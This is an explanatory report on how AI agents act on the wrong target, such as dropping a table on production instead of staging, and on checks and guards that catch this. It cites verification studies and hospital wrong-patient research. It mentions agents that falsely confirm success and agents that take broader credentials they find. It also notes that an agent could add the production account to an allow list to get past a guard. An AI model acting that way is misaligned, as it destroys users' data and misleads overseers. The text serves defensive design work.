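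The mistakes in this study were in code, and the agents were working in the right project, so its figures may not apply to wrong targets. With a wrong target, telling the agent only that verification failed could even be risky. An agent that has deleted `orders_test` from production may repeat its check on production, find nothing wrong, and start deleting related tables in case those were the problem. Repairs caused damage in the coding study too, where the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Telling the agent that staging still contains `orders_test` would give it a fact that conflicts with its report, but someone would first have to check staging over a separate connection.

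## How a check can work out the target again

To check whether `orders_test` still exists on staging, an agent has to know which server staging is, and it can't rely on the address it used for the deletion. It has to go back to the developer's request and work out the target again without reusing the first result, a process called independent re-resolution. The harness can do most of this, since saving a message and comparing two numbers take no judgement.

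Let *a* be the action's target, as before, and let *B* be the set of objects that the second resolution finds. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Before the agent starts, save the request word for word, with the sender and the time.
2. Give the saved request to a second resolver, without the agent's answer, notes or settings. It returns *B*, every object that fits the request.
3. Over the connection that the action will use, ask the system to identify itself. The reply gives *a*.
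4. Compare *a* with *B* by identifiers that do not change. Go on only if *B* contains *a* and nothing else.
5. Test a property of *a* that differs between the likely candidates.
6. Carry out the action, then test its effect on the object in *B*.
7. If step 3, 4 or 5 gives a mismatch or no clear answer, stop and ask the person who sent the request. Do not undo, repeat or repair anything.

In step 2, the resolver returns every object that fits, because returning only one would hide any ambiguity. The confidence gate that Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested keeps all plausible candidates for the same reason. If *B* contains *a* along with other objects, the request is ambiguous. If *B* does not contain *a*, at least one of the two resolutions is wrong.

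### The staging example, step by step

At 14:02 the developer writes, "Please delete the test table orders_test from the staging database," and the harness saves that sentence. The agent's notes list the staging database's address as 10.0.3.7, which is actually production's address. A second resolver that started from the notes would repeat the mistake, but one that started from the developer's sentence would have to look up the address, because the sentence doesn't contain one.

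For step 2, the harness opens a fresh session without the notes or the `DATABASE_URL` variable, and gives it the sentence and access to the company's server inventory. The session searches for staging databases in the developer's project, `shop`, and finds one entry, `shop-staging-db`, with the address 10.0.7.21 and the system identifier 7412093385517290113.

The session has no access to the agent's choice of server, so that choice can't bias it toward agreeing. Anthropic's monitor showed a similar bias, flagging far fewer dangerous actions when it could read the agent's reasoning.

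For step 3, the harness sends a query over the agent's own connection:

`SELECT system_identifier FROM pg_control_system();`

PostgreSQL generates this number when someone first sets up a server's data, and it stays the same even if the server's name or address changes. The reply is 7203318840261754927.

Step 4 catches the error. The two numbers differ, and the inventory lists the second one under `shop-prod-db`. Comparing database names would have missed it, because both servers have a database named `shop`.

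Many other systems offer a similar way to identify the target. `aws sts get-caller-identity` returns the ID of the AWS account in use, and `git rev-parse --show-toplevel` returns the top folder of the current repository. A permanent customer number identifies a customer record.

Step 5 is there for cases where the identifiers match but the target is still wrong. Suppose the operations team had created staging by restoring a copy of production's disk. The system identifier is part of the data files, so both servers would return 7203318840261754927, and an agent connected to production would pass step 4. The harness therefore also asks for the time of the newest order:

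`SELECT max(created_at) FROM orders;`

Staging receives no customer orders, so its newest order should be as old as the copy, say nine days. If the newest order is from 14:05 today, the agent is almost certainly on production.

In *Verify by Doing*, one agent does a task and another, the evaluator, inspects the result. The evaluator has a written procedure for choosing such a test, in which it states the competing interpretations and then looks for the smallest read that could distinguish them. It can still misread what it finds. In one case it mistook a file's save time for a report's business date, put all six invoices in the oldest overdue category, and replaced a correct report with a faulty one. A check that relies on the newest order could fail in the same way if an automated test writes fake orders to staging every few minutes. It would then be better to test whether the orders have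 real payments attached.

Now suppose the agent had the right address from the start. The server at 10.0.7.21 returns 7412093385517290113, its newest order is nine days old, and the deletion goes ahead. For step 6, the harness runs `SELECT to_regclass('public.orders_test');` before and after the deletion, using the address from the inventory rather than the one in the agent's settings. The query returns the table's name the first time and nothing the second. If the table were still there, the deletion would have failed on the right server, and the agent could investigate it as an ordinary fault.

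When the address is wrong, the harness skips from step 4 to step 7 and writes to the developer: "You asked for staging. The agent is connected to shop-prod-db at 10.0.3.7. The inventory lists staging as shop-staging-db at 10.0.7.21. Which one did you mean?"

The agent should not simply switch to the other address, because a mismatch does not show which of the two resolutions was wrong. The inventory might be out of date. Repairing a wrong deletion is even riskier. If the agent recreated `orders_test` on production from staging's copy, production would have a table with the right name but the wrong contents, and the loss would be harder to notice.

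### How independent the second answer is

Working out the target again is useful only if it can avoid the mistake made the first time. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* criticises the common advice to "add another verifier" for its unstated assumption that the new verifier has independent evidence. The table ranks six ways to work out the target again, from the least independent to the most.

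| Second look | In the staging example | Fault that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Read the same identifier again | Query 10.0.3.7 a second time | Any mistake in choosing the address |
| Repeat the search in a fresh session | Read the settings file again | A wrong entry in the file |
| Search by a different property | Find the server that the release tests use, instead of the one labelled "staging" | A mistake that affects both entries in the same settings |
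| Use a different source | Look in the server inventory | A wrong record that feeds both sources |
| Give a second agent only the request | Let it choose where to look | An unclear request, or a bias that both agents share |
| Ask the person who sent the request | Show the developer which server the agent has reached | A slip by the developer, or a question that hides the target |

A fresh session gets rid of whatever built up in the old one, such as a forgotten change of folder or a misread note. It would help an agent that had misread a correct settings file, but not if the file listed production's address as staging's.

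Two sources with different names may still share a fault. For example, a deployment dashboard and a command-line tool may both read the same service registry. If someone registered production's address under `staging`, both will return the wrong address. The team has to trace where each source gets its data. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem with sensors in *ADF-EA*, a system for agents that control physical devices. For one heating task, they require the temperature readings to come from a different provider than the heater, but they note that different identities in the data do not prove that the sensors are physically separate or statistically independent.

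The second agent's place in the table depends on what it reads. A reviewer that takes the address from the first agent's notes or summary is no more independent than an agent that reads the same identifier again. A reviewer that gets only the request but opens the same settings file repeats the search in a new session. Using a different model does little to fix either problem. In the controlled tasks of *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, changing the source of evidence helped substantially more than changing the model, so a team that can make only one change should probably change the source.

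Asking the developer comes last in the table because every other method starts from the words of the request or from something derived from them. If the developer typed "staging" but meant the server for customer demonstrations, only the developer can be sure of that. The question has to include the actual target, such as `shop-prod-db`, so that the developer can see if it is wrong. The developer will say yes to "Delete orders_test from staging?" because it only repeats the request.

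### Before the action and after it

When an action can't be undone, the agent needs to complete steps 1 to 5 before acting. Completing them after a deletion could show that the table was gone from production, but could not restore it. The same is true of an email to the wrong Alex or a payment to the wrong supplier. *Verify by Doing* tries each task several times and keeps the best result, which works only where someone can isolate or reset the environment. The paper lists irreversible actions among its limitations.

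The check should also run as close to the action as possible. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* points out that correct evidence can become obsolete between a check and the write that follows it. A colleague might move the name `staging` to a new server, or another process might switch the selected cluster. In PostgreSQL, the harness can narrow the gap between check and write by reading the system identifier and dropping the table in one transaction on one connection. PostgreSQL can undo a `DROP TABLE` until the transaction commits, so the harness can drop the table, compare the identifiers, and commit only if they match.

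It helps to look for changes where none should have occurred. The harness can save the lists of tables on staging and production before the deletion, then compare them with the lists afterwards. The developer's request should remove one table from staging and none from production. If production has lost a table, something went wrong, even if the agent's own check passed. Table lists work better than row counts because customers add rows to production all day, while the set of tables rarely changes. The evaluator in *Verify by Doing* can make this kind of comparison when it has a snapshot from before the task.

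The harness can also search each system's log for changes the agent's account made in the past hour. PostgreSQL, for example, can log every command that creates, alters or drops a table. If the request was about staging, a `DROP TABLE` in production's log probably means the agent acted on the wrong database. This search doesn't require any assumption about where the action landed, but the agent needs its own account, and the search covers only the systems whose logs someone thought to include.

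### Two designs that include the target in the check

*Verify by Doing* and *ADF-EA* both make the right target a condition of success, which a same-target check leaves out.

In *Verify by Doing*, the evaluator works from written criteria. Each criterion consists of the requirement, a plan for checking it, the evidence that would refute it, and what to conclude if evidence is missing. Under the criterion mentioned earlier, success on the wrong subject is refuting evidence, so in the staging example a missing table on `shop-prod-db` would count against the agent.

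The rule for missing evidence would also be useful because it limits the evaluator's conclusion to the effect it observed. An evaluator that couldn't reach staging could report that the server at 10.0.3.7 no longer has the table, but not that the table is gone from staging. The agent that does the task has two related sets of instructions, one to tie each change to the intended file or entity and another not to copy an entity from an earlier attempt into a new one.

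However, this evaluator is less independent than step 2 requires. It sees the first agent's tool calls and results, and is instructed to use them before repeating a query. This saves effort, but also makes it easy for the evaluator to accept 10.0.3.7 as staging. The same model filled every role in the main experiments, and the paper acknowledges that the agent, evaluator and reviewer may share errors in interpreting evidence. The paper's measure of how often agents verify their work includes later reads of the same object, so an increase would not show that agents had become better at noticing a wrong target.

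Li and colleagues build the target into a contract for each thing a device can do. A contract has four parts:

- when the agent may use the capability
- what effect it should have
- what evidence would establish that effect
- what the agent may do if something interrupts it

A reading counts as evidence only if it comes from the right source, belongs to the right execution, concerns the right target and is recent enough. The system accepts a task as complete only when every obligation has a record that meets these conditions.

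Suppose a household robot has to put a bottle in one cabinet but opens the cabinet next to it. A same-target check would pass because the cabinet it checks is open. Under the contract, that isn't evidence about the cabinet in the task, so the robot can't go on to the next step.

The contracts also support the rule against repairs in step 7. In one test, the temperature readings were in the right range but belonged to the wrong sample. The system did not treat them as proof that the heating had worked or that it had failed, because they contained no information about the right sample. The agent may retry only with valid evidence that the intended effect is missing. Without it, the agent may only look again or stop.

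Li and colleagues also prove that there are uncertainties no check can resolve. Suppose a device may or may not have carried out a command, every available observation is the same in both cases, and the command must not be carried out twice. The agent can't tell the cases apart, so it has to act the same way in both. If it retries, it will repeat the command when the first attempt worked, and if it doesn't, it will leave the task unfinished when the first attempt failed. The same reasoning applies to targets. If staging and production give identical replies to every query an agent can make, any rule that lets it delete a table from one will also let it delete the table from the other, so someone with more information has to decide.

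The guarantee in *ADF-EA* also depends on a correct task specification, including the target. If someone had entered `shop-prod-db` as the target in the staging example, evidence from production would have met every condition and the system would have approved the deletion. An early version rejected commands that were in the wrong order or over budget, but missed all eight with a wrong target because it had no data linking each task to its object. After the researchers added that link, it caught such errors in a new set of tasks. The design can keep an agent to the specified target, but the first two steps of the procedure are still needed to find the right one.

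### Cost and false alarms

Resolving the target a second time adds work, and the first answer is usually right. With the earlier illustrative rates and a repeat rate of 20%, a second resolution raises 59 alarms in 1,000 tasks, 40 of them real. If each check takes one minute and each alarm takes someone ten minutes to handle, the total is 1,590 minutes, or about 40 minutes for each wrong action prevented. At a repeat rate of 90%, the time for each wrong action prevented rises to just over four hours.

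As with the confidence gate, whether the full procedure is worth running depends on how much harm a wrong action does. Suresh Babu and Indukuri give each kind of action a risk weight, which they use to score errors. A team could also use such weights to decide which actions need the full procedure. For example, a change that is easy to undo might get only a quick identity check.

The extra work does not always mean more model calls. In tests on household tasks, Li and colleagues' system read the state of the environment 899 times, compared with 582 for an agent without it, but model calls fell from 129 to 122. In another test, where half of the runs could not be completed, model calls rose from 89 to 118. The system checked much more than the target in both tests, so checking only the target should take less work.

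A check can raise fewer false alarms if it distinguishes a mismatch from a failure to get an answer. *Verify by Doing* describes two failed attempts to open a spreadsheet of press contacts, in which the tool reported that the spreadsheet did not exist. The evaluator then used another operation with the same identifier and got the rows. A check that treated the first reply as a mismatch would have raised a false alarm. The harness should try another permitted method before it interrupts anyone, and if that also fails, it should tell the developer that it could not confirm the target.

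Some false alarms are also useful. If the operations team rebuilt staging last week and forgot to update the inventory, the procedure will stop an agent that has the right server. The developer loses ten minutes, but somebody can correct the entry so the next agent won't hit the same problem. This works only if someone is responsible for the inventory.

### Requests with no single answer and inventories that are wrong

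If a folder holds three old launch plans, "delete the old launch plan" fits all three, and rereading the instruction won't settle which one the user meant. Two resolvers might both pick the most recently edited plan, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Resolvers can avoid this by returning every plan that matches. The agent can then ask the user which one to delete. Its question should include details that distinguish the plans, such as the owner and date, because a list of three identical titles wouldn't help the user choose.

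Some requests refer to several objects. "Delete the old launch plans" may mean all three, in which case *a* is also a set and step 4 has to compare the two sets in full. The agent would delete any plan in *a* but not in *B* by mistake, and would leave behind any plan in *B* but not in *a*. A mistaken deletion is usually worse, so a plan in *a* but not in *B* should stop the deletion even if the agent has found everything else. The search must also be complete, because a resolver that reads only the first page of results may return one plan and make an ambiguous request look clear.

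Most wrong entries in an inventory cause false alarms, because they don't match the server that the agent correctly chose. An entry hides an error only if it points to the same wrong server that the agent chose. Such an entry matters more than a missed update, and it can easily occur when the inventory and the agent's choice come from the same source. If the settings files list production's address under `staging` and a script fills the inventory from them every night, the inventory will have the same error by the next morning, and step 4 will find no mismatch.

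To prevent this, the script could take each server's identifier from the server itself, and a person could confirm the server's environment when the team creates it. The inventory should also list each system identifier only once. If `shop-staging-db` and `shop-prod-db` share an identifier, somebody either copied an entry or built one server from the other's disk. Either way, step 4 can't tell them apart, and the harness should not let an agent delete anything from either server until a person has found out why they share it.

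## How much an independent check helps: the measurements

None of the studies below measures the chance that an AI agent's second resolution lands on the same wrong object as its first (the repeat rate). The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors sometimes order a drug or a test for the wrong patient and researchers have tried several ways of making them check.

### Doctors who order for the wrong patient

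Suppose a doctor is about to order insulin for one patient when a nurse asks about another. The doctor opens the second patient's record to answer, forgets to switch back, and places the order there. The open record is ambient context, and it shows the order the doctor entered.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, counted wrong-patient orders without relying on reports. They searched hospital records for retract-and-reorder events, in which a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten. Of 223 events they checked, 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, that is 58 per 100,000 orders, whereas voluntary reports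 had suggested about nine such errors a year at an average hospital. If agents' errors follow the same pattern, the publicly known cases are a tiny share of the total.

The researchers then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians, who had 901,776 ordering sessions, to one of three groups. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age, and had to click once to confirm it. Another group had to type in the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen. The control group worked as before. Compared with the control group, the odds of a retract-and-reorder event were 16% lower with the alert (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98) and 40% lower with re-entry (0.60, 0.50 to 0.71).

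The alert is close to a same-target check, because it takes the name from the open record and a doctor can click it without thinking about whom the order is for. Re-entry is closer to a second resolution, because the doctor has to supply details of the intended patient, which the software compares with the open record. If every surviving error were a repeat of the doctor's first mistake, the repeat rate would be about 84% for the alert and 60% for re-entry, so even the better check would have let most errors through.

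Re-entry is not always independent of the open record. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (Lombardi, 2016) describes a similar system at a hospital in the Bronx. Its prompt covered about three quarters of the screen and left the patient's details visible behind it. A doctor who copies the initials and birth year from there will pass the check even if the wrong record is open. Lombardi reports that wrong-patient events still fell by 35% during an eight-week pilot, from 6.125 to 4 a week. However, the comparison had no control group, and the later figure is based on only about 32 events.

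Slowing clinicians down also seems to help. *Intercepting wrong-patient orders in a computerized provider order entry system* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) tested a prompt in five emergency departments. The prompt asked clinicians to confirm the patient's identity and stayed on the screen for at least 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% at first (from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch) and were still 24.8% below the original rate two years later. This reduction was larger than the one from Adelman's alert, although both asked only for a confirmation.

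The two studies differ in design and setting, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. But re-entry added 6.6 seconds to each session in Adelman's trial, according to Lombardi, and that extra time may account for some of its advantage over the alert. This part of the benefit probably would not carry over to AI agents, because a 2.5-second pause gives a distracted doctor time to reread the name but does not change a language model's state.

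Clinicians looked at Green's prompt for only 4.2 seconds on average, but nearly all the prompts appeared when the clinician already had the right patient, so preventing each error took 1.5 hours of clinicians' time.

Limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time did not reduce wrong-patient orders in a randomised trial with 3,356 clinicians and 4,486,631 order sessions (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019, *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*). US guidance had recommended the limit because earlier research traced most of these errors to interruptions, after which clinicians stayed in the wrong record. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* explains that the guidance has since dropped the recommendation because other studies also found no benefit and clinicians worked around the limit, for example by using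 a colleague's login.

Making the objects easier to tell apart may help as much as a check. Columbia University reports that the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36% at one neonatal unit after staff added the mother's first name to newborns' temporary names, changing "Babygirl Jackson", for example, to "Wendysgirl Jackson". Photographs may work similarly. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers 2,558,746 orders and found significantly fewer errors when the record's banner showed the patient's face. At a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of these events when the record had a photograph. None of these three studies was a randomised trial, and records with photographs may differ from those without. Montefiore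 Einstein describes a randomised trial design that includes verification alerts with and without a photograph.

The retract-and-reorder measure counts an error only if the clinician notices it within ten minutes. It therefore misses orders that a doctor never realizes went to the wrong patient, which are the cases closest to an agent's false confirmation. An agent that always accepted its own false confirmations would record no errors on this measure. A prompt that helped clinicians notice their errors afterwards would raise the count, even if they made no more errors than before.

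### A second source or a second model

A team that adds a second check to an agent's work can change the model that does the checking, the data it reads, or both. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* measures the two effects separately. Its benchmark expands 48 task templates for job schedulers, data pipelines, storage and access management into 2,880 scenarios with different data and faults. In each scenario, an agent proposes one action and the check tests whether that action is still safe. For example, moving a database's structure from version 4 to version 5 requires an approval, and someone may have revoked it since the agent last looked.

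In every check, a small model, Qwen3-4B, first read a second interface to the data the agent had used. In a second call, either the same model or Phi-4-mini read either the same source or a separately updated copy. The action went ahead only if both calls approved it. The table shows the percentage of 849 unsafe proposals that each combination approved.

| | Both calls read the same source | Second call reads a separate copy |
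|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2 | 33.3 |
| Two different models | 62.9 | 22.9 |

Changing only the source lowered unsafe approvals by 40.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33.1 to 47.9), compared with 11.3 points (3.8 to 21.5) for changing only the model. When the shared source was out of date, two different models approved 81.7% of unsafe proposals, but only 7.3% if one of them read a separate copy. When every source was out of date, two models with separate sources approved 41.4% of unsafe proposals.

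The pattern does not depend on these particular models. Another version of the experiment replaced them with simple rules whose errors were independent by design. Two sets of rules still approved 65.9% of unsafe proposals when they read the same source, compared with 22.8% when they read separate sources.

A check can also look good by blocking nearly everything, so the next table adds the percentage of scenarios that ended safely without a person's help. Both columns are percentages of all test proposals, safe and unsafe.

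| Check before the action | Unsafe actions | Safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 55.7 |
| Qwen once, shared source | 33.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen three times, shared source, majority decides | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Two models, shared source | 27.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen once, separate copy | 16.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen twice, once on each source | 14.7 | 45.3 |
| Two models, one on each source | 10.1 | 27.5 |

Asking Qwen three times was no better than asking once. Checking the separate copy once halved the unsafe actions and, at the benchmark's assumed prices, cost the same as the three Qwen calls. Adding Phi-4-mini lowered the unsafe share further but left much more work undone, because it rejected 62.8% of the safe proposals it read from the separate copy.

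The benchmark also includes a controller that chooses a check from visible signs such as the age of the data. It kept unsafe actions to 1.9%, with 38.2% safe outcomes, and passed 31.4% of cases to a person. But when the training data left out one type of fault, the share of unsafe actions on that fault rose to 16% and 26% in the two worst cases, above the 5% target. A team that calibrates its checks on cases of outdated data should therefore not expect the same error rate when an agent has the wrong server.

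Giving the agent better evidence was less effective than blocking its action. In 192 cases, an agent that had made an unsafe proposal got one chance to reconsider. Its new proposal was still unsafe 92.2% of the time when it saw the same source again and 69.8% of the time when it saw the separate copy.

All the models in these tests were small enough to run on one laptop. A second source can help only a checker that can interpret it, and an external test did not reproduce the source effect. That test used 240 questions from FinQA, a collection of questions about financial documents, with errors planted in the tables. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of unsafe answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer.

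The benchmark's faults are outdated facts about the right object, so the separate copy always describes the object the task is about. When an agent has the wrong object, the checker first has to work out which entry to read, and the benchmark doesn't test that step. The 40.9 points therefore don't measure how much a separate source lowers the repeat rate for wrong targets.

### Changes between the check and the action

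The paper also reports tests on a working local web service with an SQLite database. Each of eight methods ran on the same 216 episodes. With no check, 20.8% of episodes ended in an unsafe action. Two models that shared a cached copy of the data reduced this to 9.3%, and letting one of them read the database directly reduced it to 5.6%. The difference between 9.3% and 5.6% was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

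In 36 of the episodes, another program changed the database between the last check and the action. All 12 unsafe actions that the two models with separate sources missed came from these episodes. Both models had read correct data that then became outdated, so more checks before the change would have made no difference.

A guard that tested every precondition inside the same transaction as the change allowed no unsafe actions in 216 episodes (95% upper bound 1.4%). It completed 81.0% of the tasks safely, compared with 40.7% for the two models with separate sources. A weaker version that skipped some preconditions, such as approval, allowed nine unsafe actions in the 36 episodes with a late change.

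Such a guard would stop a wrong-target action only if at least one of its preconditions is false for the wrong target. "The table exists and nobody is using it" can be true of `orders_test` on both staging and production. A guard with only that condition would allow the deletion on either server, with or without the transaction.

### Separate programs and separate agents

The concern that separate safeguards may fail together is much older than AI agents. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on programs that different people had written independently for the same job. The programs' failures were correlated, according to Sion and April's summary in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026).

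Correlated failures can undo most of the benefit of a second program. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. If the second program fails on a tenth of the inputs on which the first fails, both fail on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often. That tenth corresponds to the repeat rate.

Sion and April apply this concern to coding agents. If an agent misreads a specification, its program and tests may share the mistake, and the tests will then pass. In their experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and tests for each. A second session of the same model, without the first session's conversation, then wrote tests from the specification alone and added more after reading the program. The researchers compared the tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults and averaged the results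 over five runs.

The agent's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults and the fresh session's tests caught 95.4%. The fresh session did better on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34 (*p* = 0.006 after correction). A fresh session of GPT-5.5, from another company, caught 85.1%, the same as the original agent. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at this task.

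The fresh session worked in stages, and most of the faults that only one stage caught were caught by the tests it wrote before seeing the program. In that stage it also asked about points that the researchers had deliberately left open in one specification, such as whether an empty request key was valid, which the original agent never did. In the case of an agent acting on the wrong object, the equivalent would be a second resolver that finds two staging databases and asks which one the user means.

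The agent's program was correct in all 15 runs, so the experiment did not produce the shared misreading it was partly designed to study. The fresh session's advantage came from cases that the agent handled correctly but did not test. This result supports using a fresh session, but it is not direct evidence that a fresh session would find the right server.

The fresh session's tests also raised many false alarms. After the researchers corrected a fault in their own test software, 8 of the 15 correct programs still failed at least one test, although only 0.7% of the tests were wrong. If a program has to pass every test, a few wrong tests can block many correct programs.

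### Votes among several agents

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) claims a much larger benefit from having several agents vote. To change a cloud system, an agent submits a contract that states the change and the conditions it must preserve. A panel of two, four or seven agents, depending on the risk, then reviews the contract. The panel members can't make changes themselves. They use different models and have roles such as security auditor or database administrator, and some can veto the proposal.

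He and Yu ran 120 unsafe scenarios five times each. An agent that reviewed its own proposals approved 18.5% of the unsafe ones, while a panel approved 0.3%, or about two of the 600 runs. The panel also rejected 3.1% of safe proposals. When all the panel members used the same model, the panel approved 21.0% of the unsafe proposals, no better than one agent reviewing its own work.

He and Yu attribute the last result to failures that the panel members share. However, model strength confounds the comparison, because the single-model panel used a compact model, while the mixed panel could also draw on two much stronger ones. Some of the mixed panel's advantage may also have come from seeing more of the evidence, since each member could read only certain parts of the system's state, and these parts could differ between members. Replacing the specialised roles with generic ones raised unsafe approvals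 to 14.8%. In a simulation where the members' failures were fully correlated, unsafe approvals were 8.4%.

He and Yu built the prototype, generated the scenarios from templates and labelled them themselves, so the 0.3% needs an independent test. The figure is also weak evidence about wrong targets. They mention agents that confuse production with staging as one reason for their design, but the unsafe scenarios they describe involve other hazards, such as deleting the only usable backup. A change counts as safe if it preserves the conditions in the contract, and dropping `orders_test` from production might preserve all of them.

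The panel also receives the proposing agent's observations and reasons, but the contract doesn't include the user's original request. All seven votes may therefore rely on the proposing agent's identification of the target.

### A test with decoys

None of these studies records how often an agent's action and its check share one wrong target. An experiment could measure this with decoys, which are objects that the agent might mistake for the intended one and on which the action would succeed. It could work as follows:

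1. Build pairs of similar objects, such as two database servers that both hold a table called `orders_test`. Decide at random which one the user means in each run, so that an agent with a preference for one name doesn't appear to be choosing well.
2. In some runs, plant one known cause of error, such as a wrong address in a settings file, a cluster selection left over from an earlier task, or two customers with the same name. Leave the other runs alone.
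3. Save the complete state of every object before and after the run. The differences show what the agent changed, whatever it reports.
4. Log every read and write on every object. Checks usually change nothing, so only the log shows where they went. The log also reveals an agent that changes the wrong object and then restores it.
5. Take all the runs in which the agent changed a wrong object, and sort them by what it checked and what it reported.

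The table shows how the results might look for 100 wrong-target actions. The numbers are invented.

| What the agent did after acting on the wrong object | Runs |
|---|---|
| Checked the same object and reported success | 70 |
| Checked the same object and noticed the mistake | 8 |
| Checked the intended object and noticed the mistake | 7 |
| Checked some other object and reported success | 5 |
| Reported success without checking | 10 |

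Here 75 of the 100 wrong-target actions ended in false confirmation, 70 of them through a check on the same wrong object. This share has to be calculated out of wrong-target actions rather than all runs, because otherwise an agent that rarely chose the wrong object would seem good at checking. If these 100 actions came from 2,000 runs, for example, false confirmations would make up only 3.75% of all runs. The ten runs without a check need their own line because they have a different remedy.

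Planted errors are necessary because natural ones may be too rare. If agents chose the wrong object in 5% of runs, 1,000 runs would contain only 50 wrong-target actions, and a false-confirmation share of 75% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. But the choice of planted cause affects the result. If the experimenter puts a wrong address in a file that the agent reads for both steps, nearly all checks will reach the same wrong server. The experimenter should therefore report each cause separately and keep natural errors apart from planted ones.

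The same setup could measure the repeat rate. The experimenter would save each run just after the agent chooses its target, then have the target identified again in several ways, for example by the same agent, by a fresh session with the agent's notes, and by a fresh session with only the user's request and the server inventory. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* uses saved proposals in a similar way, so that every check is tested on the same errors. The comparison should also include runs with the right target, to measure the false-alarm rate.

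The decoys also have to be realistic. If the production server has records for only three customers and no recent orders, the agent has fewer clues than it would at a real company, and the experiment will understate how well its checks work. If the setup looks artificial, the agent may decide that both servers are part of a test and be less careful with them. The experimenter could vary the clues, for example by adding recent orders in some runs and an environment label in others, to find out which ones agents notice before they act and which only when they check.

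## Guards that fix the target outside the agent's reasoning

An agent that mistakes production for staging will send `DROP TABLE orders_test` to production. A guard is a rule that blocks the command regardless of the agent's reasoning. Common guards differ in what they compare and when.

| Guard | What it compares | When |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials for one environment | The login's permissions with the object in the command | On every request |
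| List of allowed accounts | The login's account number with a list in the settings | When the tool starts |
| Marker in the database | The environment's name, as the database records it, with the tool's settings | Before certain destructive tasks |
| Host-name prompt | The name someone types with the machine's own name | Before a shutdown or restart |
| Conditional delete | The ID or version in the request with the object's current one | As the server deletes the object |

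The target system enforces credentials and conditional deletes. Account lists, database markers and host-name prompts depend on particular tools, so an agent can get past them by using another tool or changing a setting.

### Credentials that reach only one environment

Companies that use AWS, Amazon's cloud service, often keep staging and production in separate accounts. A program acts in an account through a role, which is a set of permissions. HashiCorp's *Provision AWS resources across accounts using AssumeRole* explains that each role covers resources in its own account. If an agent can use only the staging role, AWS rejects its attempts to delete a production resource, even if every address in the agent's notes is wrong.

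Separate accounts don't help if one login can reach both. HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, describes a setup in which administrators log in to a third account and take on a role in staging or production from there. This line chooses the role:

`role_arn = var.workspace_iam_roles[terraform.workspace]`

A Terraform workspace is a named setting that selects which copy of the infrastructure to manage. If an agent selected `production` earlier and forgot to switch back, Terraform takes on the production role. The same setup can give groups of users different access, so a team could create a user for the agent that can take on only the staging role. Running Terraform with `production` still selected would then cause an error.

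Narrow credentials also have to be the only ones the agent can reach, or it may find a broader one, as the PocketOS agent did. They don't prevent mistakes inside staging, where the agent can still drop the wrong table.

### A list of allowed accounts

In *How can I verify which AWS account CDKTF/Terraform is targeting during plan?*, a Terraform user, CodegeassBala, describes how easily a tool can pick up the wrong account. Terraform reaches AWS through a plug-in called a provider. If a stack (a group of resources deployed together) doesn't specify a provider, Terraform uses whichever account is logged in.

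Another user recommended the provider's `allowed_account_ids` setting. If staging's account number is 111111111111, the team adds this line:

`allowed_account_ids = ["111111111111"]`

If the active login belongs to production's account, 222222222222, the provider fails to start, and Terraform changes nothing. But CodegeassBala pointed out that a stack without this setting still uses the current login. *Account ids* documents a similar list in Takomo, another deployment tool, which attaches the list to the stack itself.

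The list has to be on the provider, where it covers the account whose resources will change. HashiCorp documents a setting of the same name for the storage that holds Terraform's state files, with the stated purpose "to prevent potential destruction of a live environment". In the setup with a third account, that account holds the state files for both environments, so a list on the storage connection would match whether Terraform was about to change staging or production.

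The list of allowed accounts also shouldn't depend on the setting it is meant to check. A team might write a configuration that looks up the allowed account by workspace, permitting the staging account when `staging` is selected and the production account when `production` is. This would catch a login to the wrong account, but never a failure to switch workspaces. Hard-coding the account number in a configuration used only for staging is safer.

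Even a correct list can't separate two environments that share an account. An agent that can edit the configuration may also respond to the error by adding 222222222222 to the list, which looks like an ordinary repair.

### A marker inside the database

Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, protects databases by storing the environment's name in the database itself. According to the description of the original change, developers sometimes ran tests against production by accident. An anecdote in the same description is that the hosting company Heroku regularly received requests to restore databases after this happened.

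The marker is in a table called `ar_internal_metadata`. The code in APIdock's *check_protected_environments!* refuses to continue in either of these cases:

- the marker names a protected environment, which by default means `production`
- the marker differs from the environment that Rails is currently running in

Suppose an agent runs `rails db:drop` with Rails set to staging but with production's address in `DATABASE_URL`. Rails reads the environment marker in the database at that address, finds `production`, and blocks the command. Like a same-target check, this check uses the wrong address, but it catches the error because the marker identifies the database as production.

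The check protects only certain commands, because it is a step in Rails' own tasks, such as the one that drops a database (Hashrocket, *Rails protects production database*). If the agent sends `DROP TABLE orders_test` through `psql`, PostgreSQL executes it without checking the marker.

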